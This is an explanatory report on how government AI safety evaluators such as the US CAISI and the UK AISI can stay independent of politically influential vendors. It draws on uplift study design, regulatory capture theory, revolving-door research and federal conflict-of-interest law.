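# Keeping government AI safety evaluators independent of politically influential vendors

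## Who tests AI systems for governments, and what independence means

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do, or how it behaves, under conditions that the evaluator sets and describes. The evaluator is the person or body that runs the test and reports on it. Governments began evaluating the most capable systems in 2023 because they were concerned that these systems might help people mount cyberattacks or build weapons. Vendors (the companies that develop or sell the systems) run their own tests, but they have an interest in good results, so a government that buys or regulates a system wants an assessment from someone without that interest. Where possible, government evaluators test a system before the public can use it, which is called pre-deployment evaluation.

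How much anyone can rely on government evaluators' findings depends partly on whether vendors can sway the evaluators. The largest vendors have a great deal of money, employ most of the relevant technical staff, and have access to political leaders.

### The US centre and its counterparts

The main American evaluator is a small centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards laboratory. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and by October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI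 (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). This report calls the centre CAISI throughout.

When the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the centre's name in 2025, it also said that the centre would be industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research, according to MacKenzie in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The office that tests companies' products therefore also handles their dealings with government about testing. A secretary could make that change alone because the centre was based on the department's own decisions, not on a statute. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security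 center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

CAISI receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It tests American models by agreement with their developers. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release, and by then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to Edwards's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026).

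All of this is voluntary. CAISI cannot force a company to hand over a model, and it cannot block a release, whatever it finds. ABC News contrasted it with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes vehicles into walls, publishes the data and prescribes national safety standards. CAISI has a small equivalent of the crash laboratory but no authority to prescribe standards.

CAISI's results still reach decision-makers. It has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, to support evaluation at the point of purchase. Evaluators from other agencies take part in CAISI's work through a taskforce on AI and national security. Developers learn about weaknesses they can fix before launch. CAISI also writes voluntary testing guidance for companies and other laboratories. A bad report has no legal force, but a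 vendor could lose a federal customer over it or be embarrassed in front of the security agencies.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation set up in November 2023, had tested more than 30 advanced systems by late 2025. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), the UK government described AISI's testing team as the biggest of any government-backed AI body. AISI shared its results mainly within government and with the AI companies until it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025.

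Under the EU's AI Act, the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose AI models, which can be put to many different uses. The Commission is a regulator with legal powers to demand information from a model's provider, evaluate the model and impose fines.

### What a test involves, and where judgement enters

A government may want to know whether an AI system would help a beginner do something dangerous in a biology laboratory. Evaluators call this help "uplift", which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) defines as the assistance a model gives beyond what the person already knows. The most direct way to measure uplift is to give the model to some beginners, withhold it from others, and compare how they do.

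Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether chatbots help novices with laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading chatbots of the day as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet only. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the study's main measure. This is no meaningful difference.

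The researchers took unusual care to limit their own discretion. They registered the main measure before the participants began, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from. Even so, the trial required many decisions to get from the question to an answer.

The largest is the choice of test. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) examined a similar question with computer-based problems instead of laboratory work, and found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone. AISI asked non-experts to write laboratory instructions and found that AI raised their odds of producing a feasible set 4.7-fold. All three results may well be right, because beginners with a chatbot do much better on written and computer-based tasks but, with the models of mid-2025, did hardly better in the laboratory.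 An official who wanted to report a large effect, or none, could therefore do so by choosing the test, and there are good scientific reasons for using each one. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) compares human uplift studies from 2023 to 2026, with results ranging from no significant uplift to Zhang's 4.16.

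Choosing a test includes choosing what to compare the model against. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a small trial run before Beam's release, which compared the help novices got from Beam with the help they got from Kimi K3, a Chinese model already in circulation. A government can use the result to judge whether Beam adds to the danger that already exists, but the trial does not estimate how much more either model helps than a web search does. If every vendor compared its model with the last release, each could report a small increase while the total increase kept growing.

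Test results also depend on how much effort evaluators put in. Some of a model's abilities appear only when evaluators give it better instructions, extra tools or more computing time, a process called "elicitation". AISI spent two weeks improving the software around one leading model, and its score on the institute's cyberattack tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points with no change to the model itself. In another set of tests, AISI capped the amount of text a model could process to keep results comparable between models, and acknowledged that the cap understated what the models could do. Evaluators with a small budget or a short deadline will tend to find less capability, which is the result most vendors hope for.

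Hong and colleagues, facing similar decisions, used models without safety classifiers (the filters that catch dangerous requests), so the trial measured the models' underlying ability rather than that of the protected product. They gave everyone four hours of training in using AI, yet 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the model, and the researchers warn against treating their result as a worst case. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the 2025 models had often given wrong advice, while models from 2026 were more accurate. A reassuring result from the 2025 trial is therefore weak evidence that a system released now is safe.

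Someone must also decide what counts as success and how much uplift is too much. AISI scores written laboratory instructions out of ten and treats anything under five as infeasible; a cut-off of four or seven could change the headline result. Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark on one task to a fifth of its original level after the laboratory work had ended, because the materials they had supplied made the original mark unrealistic. They made the change before they knew who had been in which group, which is the right way to do it, since evaluators who have seen the results could pick a pass mark that gives the answer they want. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much uplift should worry a government.

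Finally, the wording of a summary can change the impression left by a result that nobody disputes. So few of Hong and colleagues' participants finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI raised success about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. A writer could honestly open the summary with either "no significant difference" or "probably some help". Hong and colleagues gave both, and called the benefit modest.

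Reflection's report is less careful. It describes its trial as not statistically significant, with a small sample and a significant outlier, but still concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". A trial that small cannot support this conclusion, and failing to detect a difference between two models does not show that neither of them helps. Readers can discount the claim because the vendor was writing about its own product, but the same sentence would carry far more weight in a government report.

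Settled professional standards would narrow this room for judgement, but they are still being developed. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice accompanying a draft guide to automated tests, CAISI wrote that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". Its draft on uplift studies appeared on 24 November 2026 and is open for comment until 22 February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). For now, an evaluator could make a slightly generous decision at each stage and publish the resulting report without breaking any rule.

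### Three parts of independence

An evaluator is independent if nobody who gains or loses by the result can change its choice of tests, its findings or its reports. It may still take advice from a vendor, and often should, since the vendor knows the system best. For example, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, helped fund the 2025 laboratory trial and had a representative on the advisory board that discussed the design and authorised publication. Hong and colleagues disclose this and state that the funders had no authority over the design or conduct of the study. Whether such an arrangement is acceptable depends on the facts behind that statement, such as what would have happened if the board's members had disagreed about publishing.

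Independence has three parts. Personal independence means that whoever runs the test or signs the report has no stake in the outcome, such as shares in the vendor, fees from it, or the hope of a job there. Organisational independence means that the testing body can do its work without the vendor's goodwill. A body lacks this if it depends on the vendor for model access, money or expertise and fears losing them after a harsh report. Political independence means that the people above the testing body cannot change, delay or bury a finding because of who it helps or hurts. For CAISI, those people are the head of NIST, the Commerce Secretary and the White House, and Congress controls its budget.

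An agency can have one of these kinds of independence and lack another. Its staff may own no shares in AI companies, yet the agency may depend on those companies' goodwill for access to their models. An agency may have its own money and computers, but a superior can still dismiss its director, as happened at CAISI in April 2026 within days of the director's appointment. Rules on personal finances, the oldest and most detailed safeguards in US law, address neither problem. The report first covers how regulated firms gain influence in general, then turns to the person, the organisation and the political superiors.

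Political influence here means the ability to reach those who appoint, fund or overrule the evaluator. A vendor with that ability can bypass the evaluator and talk to a minister, a senior official or a member of Congress. The evaluator may learn of the conversation only when its budget shrinks, it gets a new director or someone asks it to hold back a report. Some of this is ordinary lobbying, which is legal and sometimes useful. For example, ABC News noted that OpenAI had urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. But a company able to win an evaluator more money can probably also argue for less.

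Political influence can make a finding milder or harsher. The more familiar worry is a milder result for a favoured vendor, through an easier or shorter test or a kinder summary. But influence can also produce a harsher result for a vendor that is out of favour, or for a rival of a company with influence in government. Undue harshness may be harder to notice, because a severe report looks rigorous. NIST's list of CAISI's work includes evaluations of models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai, which have few defenders in Washington. Those evaluations may be entirely sound. But nobody who could overrule CAISI had much reason to want them milder, so their severity is poor evidence that CAISI could be as severe about an American company with allies in the White House.

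## How regulated firms gain influence over their regulators

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. Economists and political scientists developed the idea by studying railways, trucking, airlines and banks, where government agencies set prices or decided which firms could do business. CAISI does neither, so parts of the theory fit it poorly. But its reports can cost a vendor a lot of money, and much of the theory is about what firms do when an official's decision matters that much to them.

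### Concentrated gains and scattered costs

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for the industry's benefit. He reasoned that a voter who would lose a few dollars from a policy has no reason to spend an evening learning about it, while a firm that would gain millions has every reason to. If a legislator refuses favours to ten large industries, those industries will fund a more obliging successor, and voters who never noticed the refusals will offer little support in return. In exchange for the policies they want, industries provide votes and resources such as campaign contributions, fund-raising and jobs for party workers.

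Suppose a harsh report on an AI system would cost its vendor $300 million in lost sales, and hiding the problem would cost the American public the same amount in expected harm. The public's loss, spread over more than 330 million people, is less than a dollar per person. Almost nobody would read a technical report to save a dollar, but the vendor would gladly pay a team of lawyers and lobbyists to work on it.

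Stigler's main evidence was the weight limits that American states placed on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railways. He compared 48 states and found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, where railways carried freight longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks, and where the roads were better. Together these factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

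The pattern is suggestive, but Stigler claimed more than it can support. For example, road quality would also matter to a state that only wanted to protect its highways. He called the results of his second test, on occupational licensing, "not robust". Fifty years later, an essay in ProMarket listed five core weaknesses in the article, starting with the words "as a rule". Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article does not contain the phrase "regulatory capture", although readers now treat it as the founding text on the subject.

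Stigler's advice on remedies has held up better. He thought preaching to commissioners about their duty was useless, and that reformers should instead change the commission's political support and reward commissioners for something other than what they do for the industry. For AI evaluators, this would mean that pay, promotion and future jobs do not depend on the vendor's good opinion.

### An inspector who can hide a finding

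Stigler treated the government more or less as a single seller of favours, which leaves out how an official can favour a firm when the official's own superiors would object. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) offers an explanation using a model of a principal, a supervisor and an agent. In its example, a worker (the agent) makes parts, an engineer (the supervisor) inspects a sample and counts the faulty ones, and the owner (the principal) sees only how many parts arrive. If the owner could observe every payment between the other two, a flat wage would be enough to get honest reports, because the engineer would have no reason to lie. But if the worker can secretly reward the engineer, the engineer will report fewer faults and the two will share the gain. In this simple example, the engineer's reports become worthless, and the owner would do better not to hire an engineer.

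When a firm secretly rewards a regulator, it usually offers something other than cash. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a Paris accounting office and the French state tobacco monopoly and found that foremen mostly sided with the workers they supervised. Long relationships make such alliances easier to sustain, which is how Tirole explains short assignments and the practice of moving civil servants between posts.

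*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) applied the idea to regulation, with Congress as the principal, an agency as the supervisor and a regulated firm as the agent. Congress makes the decisions, but only the agency has the time and expertise to study the firm. The agency sometimes discovers the firm's true costs. It cannot forge evidence, but it can always say that it found nothing. A firm with low costs wants the agency to hide them, because an uninformed Congress will pay the firm too much.

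An AI evaluator can also keep quiet about what it finds. If it reports no serious help with weapons, the system may be safe, the tests may have been weak, or the evaluator may have withheld what it found, and an official reading the report can't easily tell which. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the agency's chance of discovering the truth depends entirely on its budget for investigation. A vendor that persuades Congress to cut an evaluator's budget can therefore benefit as it would from the evaluator's silence, without influencing anyone who works there.

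Laffont and Tirole list ways a firm can reward an agency. Bribes are possible but uncommon. Officials more often hope for a future job with the firm or its lawyers. Laffont and Tirole quote J. Ronald Fox, a former assistant secretary of defense, who warned that an officer who controlled contractors too firmly might damage his chances of a second career. Friendships encourage officials to treat their industry contacts kindly. A firm can also make life easier for the agency's managers by not criticising the agency in public, or it can work through a few elected officials who have power over the agency.

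In the model, Congress anticipates secret deals between the regulator and the firm and prevents them by paying the regulator enough to report honestly. The possibility of capture still costs the public, because Congress must pay for this honesty and weaken the firm's incentives so that the firm has less to hide. A regulator with no bribery scandals may therefore still be under heavy pressure.

### Putting numbers on the model

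Laffont and Tirole's central condition reduces to a short formula. D is the amount a bad report would cost the vendor, and k is the value to the evaluator of each dollar the vendor spends on favours. In the original notation, giving the evaluator one dollar of value costs the firm 1 + λ dollars, so k is 1/(1 + λ). Normally k is far below one, because a favour is an inefficient way to pay someone. The evaluator cannot openly take cash, a job offer is years away and uncertain, and both sides risk prosecution.

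The vendor would spend up to D to keep the report quiet, and the evaluator would value that spending at k × D. Honest reporting is therefore safe when

R ≥ k × D,

where R is everything the evaluator would lose by hiding the finding, including salary, reputation, self-respect and the risk of punishment. The numbers below are invented for illustration. If D is $300 million and k is 0.01, the vendor can offer favours worth $3 million to the evaluator, so honesty must be worth at least $3 million. On a salary of $200,000, that is fifteen years' pay.

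| Illustrative case | D | k | Evaluators to silence | Honesty must be worth, to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $300 million | 0.01 | 1 | $3 million |
| Cooling-off rule | $300 million | 0.002 | 1 | $600,000 |
| Three separate evaluators | $300 million | 0.01 | 3 | $1 million |
| Smaller penalty for a bad report | $30 million | 0.01 | 1 | $300,000 |

A cooling-off rule restricts what former officials can do for the firms they dealt with, usually for a year or more after they leave government. It lowers k, since a job is worth less to an official who must wait for it or take it in a limited form. The table assumes k falls to 0.002. The rule has no effect on friendships or campaign money. Laffont and Tirole acknowledge that it also has a drawback, because expertise in these industries is scarce. De Chiara and Schwarz's *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (2023) models this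 problem with a government that relies on experts who can hide evidence and who care about their later careers. If strict rules keep the best AI engineers out of government, the evaluator will miss more flaws, which also benefits the vendor.

If three evaluators test the same system and any one of them can expose a flaw, the vendor has to silence all three out of the same $300 million, which leaves at most $100 million for each. Honesty then needs to be worth only $1 million to each evaluator. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) reaches a similar conclusion from a more elaborate model, in which splitting tasks among self-interested regulators limits each one's discretion. Three teams are also more likely to find the flaw. If each has a 60% chance of finding it, a single team misses it 40% of the time, while three working separately all miss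 it only about 6% of the time.

Using several evaluators protects against vendor influence only if the evaluators are really separate. If three teams report to the same official, a vendor can silence them all by influencing that official. Teams that use the same test will also miss the same flaws. If one clean report is enough to win a contract, the vendor needs only the most pliable evaluator, and adding more evaluators makes it easier to find one who will comply.

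Laffont and Tirole emphasise reducing D, the amount a firm stands to lose from a bad report. A vendor will fight much harder against a finding that leads to a ban than against one that leads to a repair and a two-week delay. But a vendor with little to lose from a bad report also has less reason to make its system safe. Similarly, in their model, a firm with weaker incentives puts less effort into cutting its costs.

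Pressure from a vendor's opponents may not offset pressure from the vendor. Laffont and Tirole modelled a regulated firm and a group of environmentalists who wanted it to produce less. The firm wanted the agency to hide evidence that its costs were low, while the environmentalists wanted the agency to hide evidence that they were high. Both gained from an uninformed Congress, so their pressures added up instead of cancelling out. Consumers gained from the truth, so they had no reason to bribe the agency. The result assumes that the government cannot shut the firm down, so it may not apply in every case, but it is a reason to doubt that pressure from both AI companies and their fiercest critics will make an evaluator more accurate.

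Every row of the table also depends on someone above the evaluator wanting to know the truth. Laffont and Tirole assume a benevolent Congress and call this "clearly an oversimplification". If the evaluator's superior is on the vendor's side, the evaluator could lose their job for an honest report. R is then negative, and the vendor does not have to offer the evaluator anything.

### Persuasion and a shared outlook

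Real evaluators are often unsure what the truth is, unlike the officials in the inspector model, who know it and decide whether to reveal it. A vendor may persuade evaluators in good faith. Its engineers might explain that a test failed because of a software fault, or that a dangerous-looking answer contains an error that would keep it from working. They will sometimes be right, and an evaluator who refused to listen would publish worse reports.

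Some legal scholars therefore object to treating close relationships between industry and regulators as bad in themselves. Reiss (2014) argues that the word "capture" stigmatises these relationships and hides their benefits, since firms often have information that nobody else has and share it more readily with a friendly regulator. Tai (2019), in *Harnessing Industry Influence*, argues that firms go to the trouble of producing useful information partly because they hope to influence the outcome. If a government shuts out their influence completely, it may lose the information too.

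Evaluators judge arguments partly by who makes them. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, asked why US bank regulators adopted so many policies that banks wanted in the years before 2007. He thinks material self-interest is only part of the answer, and he describes how officials lean towards the views of people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social circles. When the new consumer finance bureau sent staff to visit a large bank in 2010, an executive mistook an employee of the bank's regulator for one of the bureau's staff. The employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

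Kwak supports the theory mainly with experiments. When researchers sorted participants into arbitrary groups, the participants gave more money to members of their own group. When researchers labelled some participants "stars" after a trivia quiz, other players offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. These are small effects in artificial settings, and Kwak accepts that it will usually be impossible to prove that such pressures decided a real policy. Still, AI evaluation has the conditions he describes. Evaluators and vendors' safety staff often have the same training and may have worked together, and the vendors' staff usually earn more and have seen the newest systems first.

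Technical difficulty increases this dependence. *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017) models an agency that can learn about a field only by watching how the firm regulates itself. In the model, outcomes favour the firm more as policy becomes more complex. The firm also invests less in regulating itself when the agency's goals differ from its own, because it fears that the agency will use that work against it. An AI vendor in that position might run fewer dangerous-capability tests or write up less of what it finds.

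Cooling-off rules do little against sincere but one-sided persuasion. Separate evaluators help if they come from different backgrounds, because three teams of former colleagues may all accept the same explanation. Evaluators could also record their provisional finding before the vendor responds, then note what changed and why, so that an outsider can later judge whether the vendor's argument justified the changes.

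### What studies of the revolving door found

Researchers can measure the revolving door, the movement of staff between an agency and the industry it oversees, better than other forms of influence because career moves are recorded. Such moves are common. Chicago Booth's *Should we stop revolving door* reports that the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, counted 789 notices filed over five years by former staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, who planned to represent outside companies before the agency. Some filed within days of leaving. The count does not show whether they had done their government jobs any differently.

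In *Effects of Regulatory Capture*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2017) linked decisions on patent applications at the US Patent and Trademark Office to the careers of the examiners who made them. Examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. They were also lenient towards firms they were likely to want to work for, which the researchers inferred from location. According to *Granted patents a result of revolving door*, an article from the patent attorney firm Boult, the study covered more than 10,000 examiners and over a million applications, and about 1,000 of the examiners left to join law firms.

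Two findings count against the innocent explanation that patent examiners simply end up at firms that file good applications. The patents they granted to those firms were of lower quality, as measured by how often later patents cited them. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture*, a later version of the study, also found that the leniency was strongest in years when firms were hiring examiners and weaker in recessions. If examiners favoured these firms only because they admired their work, the job market should not affect their leniency.

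Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found a similar pattern in credit ratings. Analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated gave those companies inflated ratings before they changed jobs, compared with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. The researchers found no sign that these analysts inflated the ratings of other companies. Credit rating analysts are a close parallel to AI evaluators because they publish judgements but cannot force companies to do anything.

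Lawyers at the SEC seem to have behaved differently. Ed deHaan and colleagues followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. Overall, the prospect of a private-sector job was associated with tougher enforcement. The researchers' explanation is that law firms pay for skill, so ambitious lawyers benefit from winning hard cases. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) also concludes that whether the revolving door looks desirable can depend on the agency or department.

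Whether AI evaluators are strict or lenient with vendors that might hire them may depend on who can see their work. SEC lawyers win cases in public, where any law firm can notice. A tester whose best discovery stays in a confidential report can impress only the vendor and a few officials, so being agreeable may help the tester's career more. Publishing findings with the testers' names would let other employers reward skill. This is an inference from other professions, and researchers are unlikely to test it soon with the methods used on patent examiners, because CAISI's few dozen evaluations are far too few to reveal a bias that took a huge set of patent decisions to measure.

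### How much proof a charge of capture needs

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as a process that consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". On their account, a critic alleging capture should state what the public interest required, specifically enough for others to dispute, and show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry. The critic should also show that the industry deliberately did something effective enough to have plausibly caused part of the move. People who suspect capture often point to an industry that benefited and a regulator who knew its executives, which Carpenter and Moss consider far too little evidence.

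Few alleged cases of regulatory capture meet a strict standard of proof. Carpenter and Moss discuss an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new railway regulator, because it would come to share the railways' views. Scholars have long quoted the letter as evidence of capture, but it is only a prediction by a man with an interest in the outcome. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, the old airline regulator, is probably the closest American case, but even there the industry's role has not been firmly proven. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's support for a larger CAISI budget is not proof of capture, since a company might want either a more capable evaluator or one that feels indebted to it.

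Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new agency. Under weak capture, which they expect to be fairly common, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but does not eliminate them. Evidence that vendors had softened some CAISI reports would therefore be a reason to repair the centre, and only much worse evidence would justify closing it. Carpenter and Moss call it "corrosive capture" when firms weaken rules or enforcement, unlike in Stigler's cases, where firms obtained rules that kept competitors out. Corrosive capture is the more likely danger for voluntary testing. If testing became compulsory and expensive, large vendors might also gain from requirements that small ones could not afford.

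Carpenter and Moss admit that their high standard of proof may cause researchers to miss some real capture. The standard implies that an evaluator should keep documents that could prove or disprove a charge of capture, such as successive drafts and a log of every contact with the vendor. A government needs less proof to adopt a safeguard, just as a company can require two signatures on a cheque before any theft has occurred.

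### The AI industry's money and access

In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how companies influenced it. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 advocacy, ten influence over academic research, and nine control of information. The experts worried mostly about missing or weak regulation, which is close to what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. The study collected expert opinion and did not measure how much influence the companies had.

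Since then, people with large stakes in AI have spent heavily on elections. Much of the money has gone to super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns but cannot give to candidates directly. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz holds a stake in OpenAI, gave $12.5 million to the super PAC Leading the Future in 2025, according to *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026), a critical survey by the watchdog group Revolving Door Project. That gift was larger than CAISI's annual budget. He gave another $11.9 million that year to Fairshake, a super PAC that supports the cryptocurrency industry.

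The same survey reports that Google and the chip maker Nvidia each gave $1 million to President Trump's inaugural fund. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin gave more than $400,000 to the Republican National Committee in May 2025. The industry's suppliers have also increased their lobbying. Oklo, a nuclear power company backed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised its lobbying spending from $520,000 in 2024 to over $2.4 million in 2025. Some of the donors also sit on the president's council of science advisers.

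Access may matter more than any of these sums. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in an interview that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told him to call whenever he needed to reach the president, and that officials had been available every time. Lutnick's department includes CAISI, so an executive with that kind of access could bypass its testers.

The Revolving Door Project also notes that Huang urged lawmakers on 3 December 2025 to oppose a bill that would have allowed states to regulate AI, and that Trump issued an executive order on the regulation of AI companies the following week. Huang had a motive and acted, and a favourable decision soon followed. But the administration had been working to reduce AI regulation for months and might have issued the order anyway. To meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, a critic would need evidence that Huang's appeal changed what the White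 House did, such as an earlier draft of the order or testimony from someone who worked on it.

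## What federal ethics law requires of a person who evaluates AI

Most of the influence described so far is legal. An executive may call a cabinet secretary, and a super PAC may spend as much as it can raise. Federal ethics law is aimed more narrowly at money that officials personally stand to gain or lose from their work. For an AI evaluator, that mostly means shares, outside jobs and job offers. The rules are detailed and sometimes strict, and officials can go to prison for breaking them.

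### The criminal conflict statute

Section 208 of title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime for federal officials to work on a matter in which they have a financial interest. An evaluator who owned $100,000 of a vendor's shares and tested its system without the agency's prior permission would break the law, even if the evaluator took no bribe and wrote a fair report. Officials can apply this rule before they start work, which is an advantage because nobody could reliably tell afterwards whether the shares had influenced the report.

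The statute applies to officers and employees of the executive branch and the independent agencies, including part-time advisers. Congress left the president and vice president out of the definition. The statute's reach otherwise depends on a few phrases. The Office of Government Ethics (OGE), which writes the executive branch's ethics rules, explains those phrases with worked examples in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009).

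The statute covers only officials who take part "personally and substantially". Directly supervising a subordinate's work counts as personal participation. Participation is substantial if it is significant to the matter, even if it does not decide the outcome. In one of OGE's examples, a personnel specialist owns $20,000 of stock in a company that her agency is investigating for fraud. She may tell the investigators whether the agency has room to hire more staff, because her part is peripheral. At CAISI, the role of an administrator who booked computer time for a test would probably be peripheral too. An engineer who chose the test questions would be participating substantially, and so would a manager who only approved the final report, because a single approval at a critical step can be enough. A director who was nominally responsible for the test but took no part in it would not have violated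 the statute.

The matter must also have a "direct and predictable effect" on the interest. OGE requires a close causal link and a real possibility of gain or loss. A gain that depends on speculative events does not count. The amount is irrelevant, so a tester with shares in a conglomerate can't avoid the rule by arguing that one AI system is a tiny part of its business.

This requirement is the most open to legal argument in AI evaluation, because CAISI's reports have no legal force. If CAISI privately tells a vendor about a fault and the vendor fixes it, the share price may never move. If a purchasing agency relies on the report to choose a supplier, the link between the report and the supplier's finances is close. Testers usually can't know in advance which will happen, so it is safest to assume that the effect meets the requirement.

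Shares in a vendor's rival are harder to classify, and two of OGE's examples reach different conclusions. In the Code of Federal Regulations' standards of conduct, an employee who owns most of a computer company may help to judge a competitor's bid, since any effect on the employee's own company would be "at most indirect and speculative". But in OGE's guidance on section 208, a member of a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) panel owns shares in the maker of the only similar drug on the market, and OGE treats that company as affected by the review. The member may still take part, but only because the holding is small enough for an exemption. The market for the most capable AI systems looks more like the drug example, because it has only a handful of sellers and a harsh report on one could help another.

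Finally, the statute treats the interests of some other people and organisations as the official's own: a spouse, a minor child, a general partner, any organisation the official serves as an officer, director, trustee, partner or employee, and anyone with whom the official is negotiating a job. The list leaves out adult children, parents, unmarried partners and close friends. A spouse's salary counts only if the matter could affect it. If a tester's husband works in a vendor's payroll department on a fixed salary and owns no shares in the vendor, a bad report on its latest model probably won't change his pay, and section 208 will not apply.

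Officials who have a conflict of interest must stay out of the matter, which is called recusal. They can return to it if they sell whatever causes the conflict. Most employees do not have to put a recusal in writing unless an ethics official or supervisor tells them to, although the Office of Government Ethics says a written record is often prudent. An outsider checking whether a tester had stayed away from a former employer's model might therefore find no record either way.

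### Testing one system, writing a standard and advising on policy

Section 208 applies only to a "particular matter", which OGE defines as a deliberation, decision or action focused on the interests of specific persons or of "a discrete and identifiable class of persons". A regulation that applies only to meat-packing companies is a particular matter, but a safety regulation that applies to every employer in the country is not. The law therefore covers three kinds of AI work to different degrees.

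Testing one company's model is the clearest case, because the matter involves a specific party. OGE's standards of conduct include a similar example, in which a Defense Department employee leads the testing of a company's new jet engine. Every rule in this section can apply to such work.

A test standard for all developers of advanced AI is still a particular matter, because those companies are a discrete class. But OGE calls it a matter "of general applicability", which has looser limits. Officials' financial interests still count, although they may hold more stock, and the separate rule on personal relationships does not apply. A tester who left a vendor last month and has sold all their shares in it may not be able to test its model, but could help write the standard CAISI uses to test every developer's models. Helping to write the standard may benefit the vendor more, because the choice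 of test can determine whether evaluators find a large effect or none.

Advice on broad AI policy may fall outside section 208. OGE's examples of matters too general for the statute to cover include advice from the president's economists on growth and a proposal for sweeping health care reform. A plan to spread AI through the whole economy would probably also be too general, so an adviser with large holdings in technology companies could work on it without breaking the conflict rule.

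However, a broad policy can contain parts that are particular matters. In the health care example, a section of the bill that limits drug prices is one, because it focuses on pharmaceutical companies. Similarly, an adviser may discuss AI and economic growth in general but would need to check for conflicts if the discussion turned to compulsory testing for the few companies that build the most powerful models. Advisers and their agency's lawyers decide where that line falls, often during a conversation that moves between broad and narrow topics, and an adviser with a conflict has an incentive to describe the subject broadly.

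### Special government employees

Many outside experts work for the government as special government employees (SGEs). The U.S. Code defines them, in section 202, as people who perform temporary duties, with or without pay, for no more than 130 days in any period of 365 consecutive days. That is two and a half days a week for a year, or six months of full-time work. Under OGE's longstanding guidance, the agency makes a good-faith estimate of the days before the appointment and generally counts part of a day as a whole one. If the estimate proves too low, the person usually remains an SGE for the rest of that year, and can therefore work more than 130 days under the looser rules for SGEs.

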